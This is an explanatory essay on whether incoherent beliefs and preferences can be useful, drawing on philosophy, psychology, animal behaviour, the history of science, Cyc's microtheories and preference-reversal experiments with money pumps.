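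The author is inconsistent, and no hidden goal or missing fact explains the inconsistency away. It does her little harm as long as she uses a few claims at a time. If she relies on ten of them for a lecture, there is a 90% chance that all ten are true. She would get into trouble if she bet her reputation that no reviewer could find an error in any of the 300, and the belief in her preface should stop her from doing that. The case is good evidence that a sensible person's plain beliefs needn't be consistent, but it isn't evidence against coherent credences, because her credences are coherent.

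### Is it enough to be nearly coherent?

If a bounded agent can't be fully coherent, perhaps it should get as close as it can. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compares coherence to an order for a perfectly cylindrical part. No machinist can make one, but a part that comes closer to the ideal will usually work better. The comparison holds only if getting closer to coherence also helps, and getting closer to an ideal doesn't always help, since a key that is almost the right shape still won't open the lock.

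In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel measure how incoherent a person's credences are by their distance from the nearest coherent ones. They prove that, for suitable measures of distance and error, moving in a straight line towards that nearest point makes the credences more accurate at every step, whatever the truth turns out to be. The accuracy argument showed that a person gains by becoming fully coherent, and this theorem shows that she also gains by going only part of the way. Staffel's later work includes the related result that if one set of credences is more accurate than another in every possible case, it is also less incoherent.

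Neither result implies that a less incoherent person is more accurate than a more incoherent one. De Bona and Staffel describe the two aims as compatible but not equivalent. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses a coin example that illustrates the difference. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2 when it should be 0.8. The table gives his average squared error for these credences and for four alternatives.

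| Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Shortfall from 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |

Joshua halves his incoherence but becomes less accurate if he raises only his credence in heads to 0.5. Raising only his credence in tails to 0.5 also leaves him incoherent, but makes him more accurate on average than the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5 would. Those are the nearest coherent credences to his original ones, so the theorem guarantees that moving towards them will improve his accuracy. But his evidence about the coin supports 0.2 and 0.8, which are much better.

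The guaranteed improvement in accuracy can also lead to worse decisions. Konek offers Joshua two bets. The safe one pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The risky one loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's real chances, the risky bet is worth 4.6 on average and the safe one 3.8. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he takes the risky bet. If he first moves to 0.5, nobody can make a Dutch book against him any more, but the safe bet now looks better to him, so he takes it and gives up 0.8 on average.

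If Joshua had relied on his mistaken credence in tails instead, he would have taken the safe bet from the start. Moving to 0.5 wouldn't have helped, because he chooses the risky bet only if his credence in tails is above two thirds. So for this pair of bets, the move can hurt him but not help him. Konek concludes that exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He doesn't reject approximate coherence, though, and proves that some path towards coherence improves both accuracy and usefulness for decisions if the two are measured in sufficiently similar ways. Staffel didn't recommend the straight line to everyone either. It suits a person who knows that her credences clash but has no evidence about which one is wrong, whereas Joshua has plenty of such evidence.

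New evidence can also make an incoherent person more incoherent through no fault of her own. Boris Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) that this can happen even if she updates her credences by Bayes' rule, the standard method. Suppose a commuter gives rain and dry weather a credence of 0.5 each. She gives 0.3 each to rain with a late train and rain with a punctual one, which add up to 0.6 when they should add up to 0.5. For dry weather, she gives 0.25 to each, which adds up correctly. If it rains, she follows Bayes' rule and divides each 0.3 by 0.5, which leaves her with 0.6 for a late train and 0.6 for a punctual one, a total of 1.2 instead of 1. If it stays dry, she ends up with 0.5 for each, which is coherent. Whether she becomes coherent depends on the weather, so it would be odd to judge her reasoning by the result.

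### Choosing a car

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024), arguing that limited reasoners often have to choose between ways of thinking that make them more coherent and ways that lead to more accurate judgments or better decisions. His main example is a buyer comparing three cars with automatic transmissions.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
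|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

One simple method is to choose the cheapest car and compare safety only if prices are exactly equal. This method never produces a cycle, because it ranks all the cars in a single order. But it makes the buyer accept a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. She can improve it by ignoring price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of one star or less. Between A and B, she ignores the $400 price difference and takes A, which is safer by 1.5 stars. Between B and C, she ignores the $800 difference and takes B, which is also safer by 1.5 stars. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she takes C over A, and her choices form a cycle.

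For someone who thinks 1.5 stars are worth $800, this is an improvement on always buying the cheapest car. It gives her a better car in two of the three comparisons and the same car in the third. But when she sees all three cars together, she rules out A because C is more than $1,000 cheaper, then picks B over C because it's safer. This is odd, because she would have bought A instead of B if C hadn't been for sale.

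A more careful buyer could avoid these problems by assigning a dollar value to safety. At $600 per star, the value of each car's safety minus its price is −$16,600 for A, −$17,100 for B and −$17,200 for C, so she ranks A above B and B above C without a cycle. This method is coherent and takes both features into account, so the example doesn't show that the best possible method is incoherent. Thorstad replies that a bounded agent often can't consider all the available information. The sums are easy with three cars and two features, but someone comparing forty cars on twenty features may reasonably prefer a shortcut, and one that occasionally produces a cycle may work better than one that never does.

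The same thing can happen with judgments of fact. Suppose someone has to decide which of two cities is larger, using five clues in order of reliability. The table gives each city's score on each clue.

| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clue 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clue 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest method is to stop at the first clue on which the two cities differ. It ranks C above B and B above A, which is consistent. A more cautious person keeps going until one city is ahead by two clues. She ranks A above B and B above C, but also C above A, and these three judgments can't all be true. But if the real order from largest to smallest is A, B, C, she gets two of the three pairs right and the simplest method gets none. If the real order is C, B, A, she gets one pair right and the simplest method gets all three.

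Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how far one can trust the first clues. Thorstad thinks the cautious method will often win, because looking at more clues brings it closer to counting all of them, which psychologists have found works well in many settings. But he didn't measure its accuracy, and he accepts that the simple method is often fairly accurate. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which 90% to 97% of comparisons met at least one of three conditions, any of which makes a one-clue-at-a-time method agree exactly with a weighted sum of all the clues. A person facing those comparisons would gain little accuracy by giving up the simple, consistent method. Thorstad claims only that accuracy and coherence often conflict, and this kind of evidence suggests that in some settings they rarely do.

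### Having more than one method

Thorstad's second argument is that a person does better with several methods, because no shortcut works well everywhere. But two methods can give different answers to the same question, and a person who uses both then contradicts herself.

Suppose a shopper thinks hard once about whether to buy muesli or granola, chooses muesli, and then keeps buying it out of habit. The box shrinks and the price rises, and she notices but doesn't reconsider. Then the shop changes hands, which prompts her to think again, and she switches to granola. Neither cereal has changed since the week before, when she bought muesli and would have done so even if the granola had been ten cents cheaper. Another shopper follows a quick rule every week and buys the higher-quality cereal. Her choices never contradict each other, but she keeps buying muesli even though the boxes are now small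 and expensive.

Thorstad denies that the first shopper simply changed her mind, because she hasn't acquired new tastes or learned anything important about the cereals. She has only started thinking again. This is true, but it makes her incoherence milder than the car buyer's. She doesn't have to prefer each cereal to the other at the same moment. For most of the year her preference is out of date, and she corrects it when she reconsiders. With so little at stake, reconsidering every week would probably waste her time.

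The contradiction is clearer if she is shopping for her Aunt Edna. Last week she judged that Edna would prefer the muesli. This week she judges that Edna would prefer the granola, but she also believes that Edna's preference hasn't changed. She can't consistently hold all three beliefs, so she has to give up last week's judgment. If she does, she is incoherent only briefly, and she has replaced a false belief with a true one.

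Thorstad's *Accuracy and Coherence*, a short summary of his argument, uses the tradeoff to explain why people seem to be less coherent than other animals, even though human thinking is more sophisticated. More complex thinking draws on more information, and people can't use all of it every time, so they may judge the same thing using different information on different occasions. This explanation is plausible, but the apparent difference may come partly from how people are tested. Psychologists have spent decades designing questions that lead people to contradict themselves, and many of those questions require language, so they can't be used to test other animals.

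De Bona and Staffel's theorem shows that a step towards coherence can improve accuracy whatever the truth is. This seems to conflict with the points above, but Thorstad explains that the theorem compares finished sets of credences and leaves out how an agent arrives at them. An agent that could move its credences to the nearest coherent ones without any effort would gain accuracy. A real agent must first find those credences, or adopt a method that yields more coherent ones. If the new method ignores useful clues, the agent can lose more accuracy than it gains.

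### The hungry animal

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) models an animal trying to get through the winter, in which an animal with circular choices survives better than one without. As Arkes and colleagues describe the model, the animal can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period, and dies if it runs out. In each period it looks for food in one of the available patches, where it may find two units of energy and may meet a predator.

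| Patch | Chance of finding food | Average change in energy | Chance of death by predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 55% | +0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | +0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |

If only B and C are available, the animal should choose C, which has more food and no more danger. If only A and C are available, an animal with moderate reserves should choose A, where it breaks even on average and is safe from predators. If it has a run of bad luck, it can move to C and recover quickly. But if only A and B are available, the same animal should choose B, because recovery there is slow and waiting to move until it is nearly starving is too risky. When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, its best choices are therefore C over B, B over A, and A over C.

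The animal in the model is coherent. It has one goal, to survive the winter, and each choice gives it the best chance of doing so. Arkes and colleagues take this as a case where an animal does better by violating transitivity, and remark that death seems "too great a cost to honor transitivity". But the choices only look intransitive because the options' labels leave out part of what the animal is choosing. "A" in one comparison means feeding at A with C to fall back on, and in another it means feeding at A with only B to fall back on. These prospects have different chances of survival, and the animal can rank them all without a cycle.

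The philosopher Samir Okasha takes a similar view, according to Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*. He thinks we should judge the animal's whole strategy and not its separate choices. An experimenter could perhaps still exploit the animal by changing the available patches after every choice. But the animal would then be wrong about which patches it could use later, and its preferences would still be coherent.

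The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes later work by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston, and gives a human parallel. A property developer renovates and sells one house at a time. She might prefer house B to house A if they were the only two on the market. But if B would take a year to finish, A would take three months, and a very profitable house, C, is likely to come up in the spring, she may do better to buy A now so that she can buy C then. Someone who saw only the two purchases might think that C should not affect her choice between A and B.

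An agent's current state can also make coherent choices look incoherent. Veit imagines a man at a conference buffet who picks steak on his first visit, salad on his second and peaches on his third. His ranking changes each time, but he isn't irrational, because he has already eaten the steak. Experiments on animals often run into this problem. As *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out, researchers can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. That experience can change the animal's state, for example by leaving it hungrier in one part of the experiment than in another. Researchers who overlook this change may mistake its effect on the animal's choices for irrationality.

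### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gives an example of a choice that looks inconsistent when a social goal is left out. At a dinner party, a basket of fruit reaches a polite guest with one apple left in it. He would like the apple but takes nothing, so that someone else can have it. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. This breaks a common rule of consistent choice, that adding an option shouldn't make a person switch between the options he already had. Here, adding a second apple makes him switch from taking nothing to taking an apple.

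Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the chooser's aims or values. The guest wants fruit but doesn't want to deprive anyone, so for him taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Arkes and colleagues agree that he may be following a consistent policy, such as taking the last item only when everyone else has had one.

Redescribing the options can excuse any behaviour, as Shah's argument about utility functions showed. A reasonable test of a redescription is whether it correctly predicts other choices. If the guest is being polite, he should take the last apple when he eats alone or when everyone else has refused it. The account of the hungry animal passes a similar test, because the model predicts which choices will form a cycle and at what energy levels. But once the car buyer has driven away in C, it makes no difference to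 her goals whether she turned down A or B, so calling these different acts doesn't make her coherent. The case for useful incoherence therefore rests much more on examples like hers than on the animal or the guest.

An experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, which Arkes and colleagues describe, is less clear-cut. Participants saw the rule that any employee who works on the weekend gets a weekday off. They had four cards, each with one fact about an employee on the front and another on the back, and had to turn over only those that could reveal a violation of the rule. Logically, these are "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off". When participants took the role of an employee, 75% chose these two. When they took the role of the employer, most chose "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off", a combination that only 2% of the "employees" picked.

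Strictly, an employer who gives a day off to someone who didn't work on the weekend hasn't broken the rule. But an employer wants to catch people who take days off without earning them, and those are the right cards for catching them. The participants may also have understood the rule to mean that only people who work on the weekend get a day off, as many people would. On that reading, their answer is logically correct. Either way, their beliefs may be consistent, and they may have answered a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask.

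Arkes and colleagues also argue that conflicting goals can make coherence impossible. They describe Daniel Merenstein, a doctor in Virginia who explained to a patient the benefits and harms of a blood test for prostate cancer. They report that the test hadn't been shown to save lives and did substantial harm. The patient declined it, later developed an incurable form of the cancer and died. His family sued, and a court found Merenstein's residency programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein then began recommending the test to all his male patients to protect himself from lawsuits, although he didn't think it was best for them.

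A doctor can face this painful conflict and still be coherent. He can care about both his patients and his own safety, decide how much weight to give each, and apply those weights consistently. He would be incoherent if he intended always to do what was best for his patients and never to risk a lawsuit, while believing that he couldn't do both. Merenstein made his intentions consistent by giving up the first one, and by his own standards his patients got worse care.

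## How can people with inconsistent beliefs act effectively?

Merenstein changed his practice because he could see that his two aims conflicted. People also have conflicting beliefs that they haven't noticed. These look disastrous in classical logic, the system in most textbooks, because a contradiction entails every statement, a result logicians call explosion. Suppose a woman believes both that the shop is open and that it isn't. She can infer from the first belief that either the shop is open or petrol is safe to drink, because an "either-or" statement needs only one true half. But she also believes the shop isn't open, so she must conclude that petrol is safe to drink. The same steps prove that petrol is dangerous, so her beliefs support every action and its opposite.

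In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, but people with inconsistent beliefs about a shop's opening hours don't conclude that they should drink petrol. This is partly because people don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and partly because they rarely have all their beliefs in mind at once.

### Why contradictions don't spread

In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) distinguishes logic, which concerns what follows from what, from reasoning, which is a way of changing one's beliefs. Reasoning often means giving beliefs up, and someone who sees that her beliefs lead to an absurd conclusion should usually doubt one of them instead of accepting it. She also has no reason to draw most other conclusions, since every belief has endless trivial consequences that would only clutter her mind. If she finds a contradiction and has no time to work out the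 best repair, Harman thinks she should sometimes put up with it and try to keep it isolated, as he recommends to most ordinary people who meet a clever paradox.

Some philosophers have used explosion to argue against classical logic. If people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs, then anyone with contradictory beliefs ought to believe everything, including things they clearly ought not to believe. Pinder, in *A normative argument against explosion*, presents this argument and Harman's objection to its first premise. If classical logic is correct, the conclusion about petrol follows from the woman's beliefs about the shop, but she has no duty to believe it.

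It would be a mistake to avoid explosion by giving up the kind of inference that produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the example of someone looking for Ann, who is either at the museum or at the concert. When a reliable source tells him that she isn't at the museum, he concludes that she is at the concert. This is the same step that led from the shop to the petrol. Some logicians reject it because it can fail if a statement can be both true and false. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, replies that nothing could be both true and false, though he admits that he can't prove this to anyone who doubts it. He thinks people can keep the inference and avoid explosion by not combining premises that conflict.

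Human memory often keeps people from combining contradictory beliefs. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, uses a standard psychological model in which short-term memory holds about six meaningful items, such as random words, for less than half a minute unless the person repeats them. Only beliefs that are active there can serve as premises or affect what the person does. The rest stay in long-term memory, which is organized somewhat like a system of files. Someone working through a long proof may show that a = b and later that b = c, yet be unable to say whether a = c, because he still believes both equations but isn't thinking of them together. Similarly, two contradictory beliefs do little harm while they stay in separate files.

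Cherniak also applies the model to the preface paradox. Asserting two things and adding that one of them is false sounds irrational, but saying that some of one's beliefs are false sounds sensible when there are too many to list, because memory is bound to contain a few errors and contradictions. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, denies that the preface writer's rational beliefs are inconsistent. Even if Lai is right, Cherniak's model of memory still explains how people cope with the many contradictions that nobody would call rational.

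### Nassau Street

Lewis had such a contradiction himself. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the nearby railroad ran north–south, and that the two were parallel, allowing a margin of 20 degrees on each belief. Even if both compass directions were off by the full 20 degrees, the street and the railroad would meet at an angle of at least 50 degrees. That is well over the 20 degrees he allowed for "parallel", so his beliefs were inconsistent.

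Lewis explained that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which "came into action in different situations". One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railroad's, and both included the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. Philosophers call this fragmentation. Each fragment was consistent, and Lewis suspected that people can reason within a single fragment by all the rules of classical logic. Once he put the fragments together, he decided instead that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

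Lewis didn't say how well he had got around before then, but *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) fills in the story. When asked which way is north, Lewis points across the road if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. To get between the street and the tracks, he walks at right angles to them. This works because the route depends only on his belief that the two are parallel, which is roughly true and belongs to both fragments. His compass directions are about 45 degrees off in each fragment, but he seldom needs them for this walk. Each fragment is good enough for its usual setting, mainly because of the true belief they share.

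Philosophers often compare a person's beliefs to a map that guides her. Egan, following the philosopher Seth Yalcin, prefers to compare them to an atlas, from which she picks a map for the occasion. A man with a single, impossible map of Princeton might give up on finding his way, or choose directions at random. Lewis acted as if he had one ordinary map of the town at some times and a different ordinary map at others.

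How effectively people with inconsistent beliefs act depends a great deal on which beliefs guide which actions. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) propose describing a person by an "access table", which lists situations and the information she can use in each. They predict that she will do what would satisfy her desires if the information available in her current situation were true. For example, to turn right, a cyclist typically begins by steering left. Competent cyclists do this, but most of them say the opposite when they explain how to ride.

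| Situation | What the cyclist goes by |
|---|---|
| Turning right | Steer left first |
| Explaining how to turn right | Steer right |

Someone with the two entries swapped could teach others to ride well but would fall off her own bike. Calling both people inconsistent leaves out the difference that determines whether they can ride. The ordinary cyclist may not have contradictory beliefs, since one could say that she has a skill and a false belief about it. Either way, she is a good example of how information can guide an action without being available for anything else.

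Access tables are also too flexible if a psychologist may add a new row for every action, because some table will then fit any behaviour, much as some utility function will. Elga and Rayo therefore want the situations to be broad enough to yield a systematic description. Egan considers how to limit the number of fragments an open and urgent question. Johnston (2022) argues against explaining inconsistency by fragmentation, although she agrees that a mind that works well can still produce inconsistent beliefs. In Lewis's case, fragmentation does seem to be a useful explanation, because two maps are enough to predict where he would point from any spot along the street or the line.

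Fragmentation can even be better than having a single body of beliefs. Egan argues that it limits the damage when a person can't help forming some beliefs unreliably. For example, a manager who can't help believing office gossip does less harm if it affects only what he says at lunch than if he also uses it to decide whom to promote. He would do better still to stop believing gossip, so the argument applies only if he can't. Separate storage also saves effort. Egan needs his beliefs about the streets of Baltimore when he drives there, and his beliefs about New Brunswick would only get in the way.

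### What local coherence adds

A fragment of someone's beliefs helps them act only if they can draw useful conclusions from it. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, describes someone who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he will drown if the dam breaks. He wants to live. If he never concludes that the dam will break, he has no reason to run and would do so only on a whim. Once he does, he also has to form an intention that fits this conclusion, such as heading for high ground. Both steps involve only a handful of attitudes, so he can take them even if his beliefs about his neighbours, his diet and the national budget are inconsistent.

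Cherniak thinks that an agent must draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs, but needn't draw them all. A person who drew none wouldn't count as having beliefs, because nothing he did would depend on them. Some local coherence is therefore necessary for acting on beliefs at all. How much coherence a person needs to do well depends on how often his plans rest on several beliefs at once.

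Experiments on fish show how useful a single inference might be. Males of the African cichlid *Astatotilapia burtoni* fight over territory, which they need to breed. Logan Grosenick and colleagues reported in 2007 that a male can work out his rivals' ranks by watching them fight. The researchers had a bystander watch A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E, arranging each result by moving the intended loser into the winner's territory. They then let the bystander choose between two rivals he had never seen fight each other.

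When choosing between A and E, the bystander tended to go to E, the weaker one. He might only have been avoiding a fish that always won and approaching one that always lost. The choice between B and D was a better test, because each had won one fight and lost one. The bystander tended to go to D. If B can beat C and C can beat D, then B can probably beat D, so D is the safer neighbour.

A fish that gets this right can avoid a dangerous rival without having to fight him first. To do so, the bystander needs a consistent ranking of five fish, but anything else he may represent can be inconsistent. Grosenick and colleagues measured which rival he approached, but didn't test whether males that make better inferences win more territory or leave more young. The inference is also useful only because fighting ability is roughly transitive in these fish. If D had a trick that worked only against B,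 the bystander would wrongly predict the winner of a fight between them.

### Have scientists succeeded with inconsistent theories?

Early calculus is a famous example. To find how fast x² grows, a seventeenth-century mathematician would increase x by a tiny amount, o. The square grows from x² to x² + 2xo + o², so the increase is 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o, and dropping the remaining o gives the right answer, 2x. This reasoning is inconsistent because it assumes o isn't zero when dividing by it, then treats it as zero to get exactly 2x. The philosopher George Berkeley criticized this in 1734, mocking the tiny quantities as "ghosts of departed quantities". Mathematicians nevertheless used such methods for well over a century, with great success in mechanics and astronomy.

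Taken literally, the assumptions that o is zero and that it isn't are inconsistent, not merely false. They did no harm because mathematicians treated o as nonzero until they had divided by it, and as zero afterwards. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest's *Chunk and Permeate* (2004), which Elga and Rayo list as congenial to their approach, models the calculus by putting the conflicting assumptions into separate "chunks" and allowing only certain results to pass between them.

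It is less certain that the mathematicians believed a contradiction. Isaac Newton also explained his results using the value that a ratio approaches as both its terms shrink toward zero, and Gottfried Leibniz sometimes described infinitely small quantities as useful fictions. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson devised a consistent theory of these quantities, in which mathematicians round 2x + o to the nearest ordinary number instead of saying that o is zero. The old method probably worked so well because it was close to consistent theories that nobody had yet written down. Its success is good evidence that people can succeed before they have made their assumptions consistent, but it doesn't show that the inconsistency helped.

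Niels Bohr's model of the atom is a weaker example of success with inconsistent beliefs than its reputation suggests. In 1913 he described hydrogen as an electron circling a nucleus and calculated the orbits with ordinary mechanics. The electrodynamics of the time implied that a circling electron would give off light continuously, lose energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. Bohr instead assumed that the electron gives off no light in certain orbits and emits it only when jumping from one to another. His model correctly gave a wavelength of about 656 nanometres for the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

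Bohr said openly that electrodynamics failed for electrons in his special orbits, so he did not contradict himself by also believing that it applied to every moving charge. Because he made this exception, his basic assumptions could all be true together, although philosophers still argue about whether other parts of his reasoning conflict. Physicists replaced his model in the 1920s, but a theory that keeps only some of an older theory's laws may be odd, incomplete and false without being inconsistent.

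A similar doubt applies to individual scientists. In 2007 the *New York Times* reported on Marcus Ross, who had written a doctoral dissertation on mosasaurs, marine reptiles that vanished about 65 million years ago. His adviser called the work "impeccable". Ross was also a young-earth creationist who believed the Earth was at most 10,000 years old. He said he was separating two "paradigms", and that the dates in his dissertation were right within paleontology.

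An animal can't have died out 65 million years ago if the Earth is 10,000 years old, but Ross seems to have believed only the younger age and to have reasoned carefully from an older one he didn't accept. This takes skill but not contradictory beliefs, just as a lawyer can argue a client's case without contradicting herself. A philosopher imagined by Egan would be a clearer example of someone with inconsistent beliefs. Her arguments convince her that nothing causes anything, yet after the seminar she plays billiards and fully expects the cue ball to move the others. She can't think about her theory and plan a shot at the same time, so Egan suggests that it may be rational for her to keep the two apart.

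### Minsky's objection and Cyc

Designers of intelligent machines have also had to choose between removing contradictions and containing them. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued that a developing intelligent system doesn't need to be consistent and that consistency may not even be desirable. He wrote that nobody is completely consistent, and that what matters is how people handle conflicts, learn from mistakes and avoid suspected contradictions. He thought such a system has to learn which deductions not to take seriously.

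If a shop is near a house and the house is near a school, then the shop is probably near the school. But someone who repeats this inference often enough can conclude that Paris is near Tokyo. The rule is useful for a step or two, and a sensible person stops before it leads to absurd results. This supports Minsky's claim that a system can be useful without being consistent throughout. The example gives less support to the idea that consistency is undesirable, because a system has to detect at least some conflicts to learn from them.

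Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people enter it as logical statements. As the collection grew, its builders gave up on keeping all of it consistent and divided it into "microtheories", which must each be internally consistent but may conflict with one another. One microtheory can treat a table as a solid object, as a furniture mover does, while another treats it as mostly empty space, as a physicist might. Dracula is a vampire in a microtheory about a novel, although the microtheory about the real world has no vampires.

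Some of these conflicts disappear once someone states the context, since "Dracula is a vampire in the novel" is compatible with there being no vampires. Others are between approximations that conflict if taken literally. Cyc's designers deliberately chose what is essentially Lewis's solution. Cyc needs consistency within each microtheory because its programs draw logical conclusions there, but it avoids the hopeless job of checking every statement against every other. However, the programs have to find the right microtheory for each question, and a question that requires two conflicting ones may get a bad answer or none.

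### When a decision needs both fragments

People have the same trouble. Cherniak describes a man called Smith who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he lights a match to look inside. Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. But he is thinking of the match as a source of light, and his knowledge of what flames do to petrol is stored in a separate part of his memory. His plan is locally coherent, because he wants to see, believes that the match will let him see, and holds it near the tank. A check for inconsistent beliefs wouldn't catch his mistake, because everything he believes about matches and petrol is true. To save himself, he needs to think at the same time that his match has a flame and that a flame can ignite petrol.

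The same failure can delay a whole field. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that bacteria aren't growing in those spots. Cherniak suggests that they filed the moulds under laboratory contamination and the clear spots under theory. They didn't consider that a mould might be releasing something that stops bacteria from growing. So separating beliefs keeps contradictory ones apart, but it also prevents people from combining beliefs they badly need to combine.

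Plans that extend over time are risky because a person may make them with one fragment of their beliefs and carry them out with another. Suppose Lewis still has his old beliefs and is on the train to Princeton. He arranges to meet a colleague at a café on Nassau Street, 400 metres northeast of a bookshop on the same street. On the map he uses on trains, the tracks run north–south and the street is parallel to them, so he validly infers that the street runs north–south. He tells his colleague that the café is up the street, north of the bookshop, and writes "400 metres north of the bookshop" in his diary. She knows that the street runs northeast–southwest, so she goes northeast and finds the café.

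When Lewis gets to the bookshop, he switches to the map he uses on the street. On this map the street runs east–west and north is at right angles to it, so he follows his diary by walking 400 metres in that direction. By Pythagoras's theorem he is then √(400² + 400²), or about 566 metres, from the café. The table shows what happens with each combination of maps.

| Map when planning | Map when walking | Diary entry | Lewis's route | Distance from café |
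|---|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | North–south | 400 m north | Along the street | 0 m |
| East–west | East–west | 400 m east | Along the street | 0 m |
| North–south | East–west | 400 m north | Away from the street | 566 m |
| East–west | North–south | 400 m east | Away from the street | 566 m |

Both maps are wrong by about 45 degrees, but he would have reached the café if he had used either one throughout. He goes wrong because he writes down a direction from one map in his diary and then follows it using the other. If he had also written that the café was on Nassau Street, he would have seen that it couldn't be due north of a bookshop on the same east–west street, and he could have stopped to ask someone.

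Other people run a similar risk when they rely on what a fragmented person tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people offer their assertions to others as evidence, and that inconsistent assertions must include at least one falsehood. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. She may never notice the conflict, and it does her no harm at home. But if the police search for the man in the drawing, they will ignore everyone she would pick from a line-up.

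Even a fragment that works perfectly for its owner may be useless to anyone else. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about Ron, a chess player who can't explain good strategy. Ron plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He keeps winning, while classmates who follow his advice lose. They would do better to ignore what he says and copy his moves.

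## Do incoherent choices cost people money?

A person can give two conflicting answers for years without harm if nobody acts on both of them. In theory, a trader can make money by doing so. Psychologists can reliably get people to contradict themselves about what a bet is worth, and a few economists have then traded against those people.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes two bets. One gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

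In their first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in several pairs like this one. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The opposite mistake, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

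Suppose a woman would rather play the safer of two bets, but says it is worth $3 to her and the long shot is worth $5. A trader who owns both bets can offer her three trades.

| Trade | Why she accepts | Her money so far |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the long shot for $5 | She said it was worth $5 | −$5 |
| She swaps it for the safer bet | She prefers the safer bet | −$5 |
| She sells the safer bet for $3 | She said it was worth $3 | −$2 |

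The trader has both bets again and $2 of her money. Nobody has played either bet, so luck doesn't come into it.

The first trade assumes that she will buy a bet at the price she would ask as a seller, and many people won't. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked other students for the highest price they would pay, the bids for long shots averaged slightly less than the bets were worth, whereas the sellers in the first experiment had asked for $3.56 more than they were worth. Braga (2003) reports in *Preference Reversal* that this kind of reversal made up 42.5% of all responses with selling prices but only 27.1% with buying prices. A trader would therefore earn less from most people than their selling prices suggest.

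Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then lowering it too little to allow for the odds, but give the odds more weight when choosing between bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also conclude that people give payoffs more weight in pricing than in choosing. If this is right, most of these people violate procedure invariance, the rule that preferences should stay the same however one asks about them, rather than having circular preferences. Braga reviews experiments that separate the two explanations and finds that intransitive preferences play only a minor part. Like the students who compared job offers, people who reverse their preferences may be coherent within each task and incoherent only between pricing and choosing.

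After a third experiment, this time with real winnings, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 participants and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only when they saw how a money pump would work, and two refused. One participant admitted that he used different methods for choosing and pricing, but said they were "sound enough" for betting.

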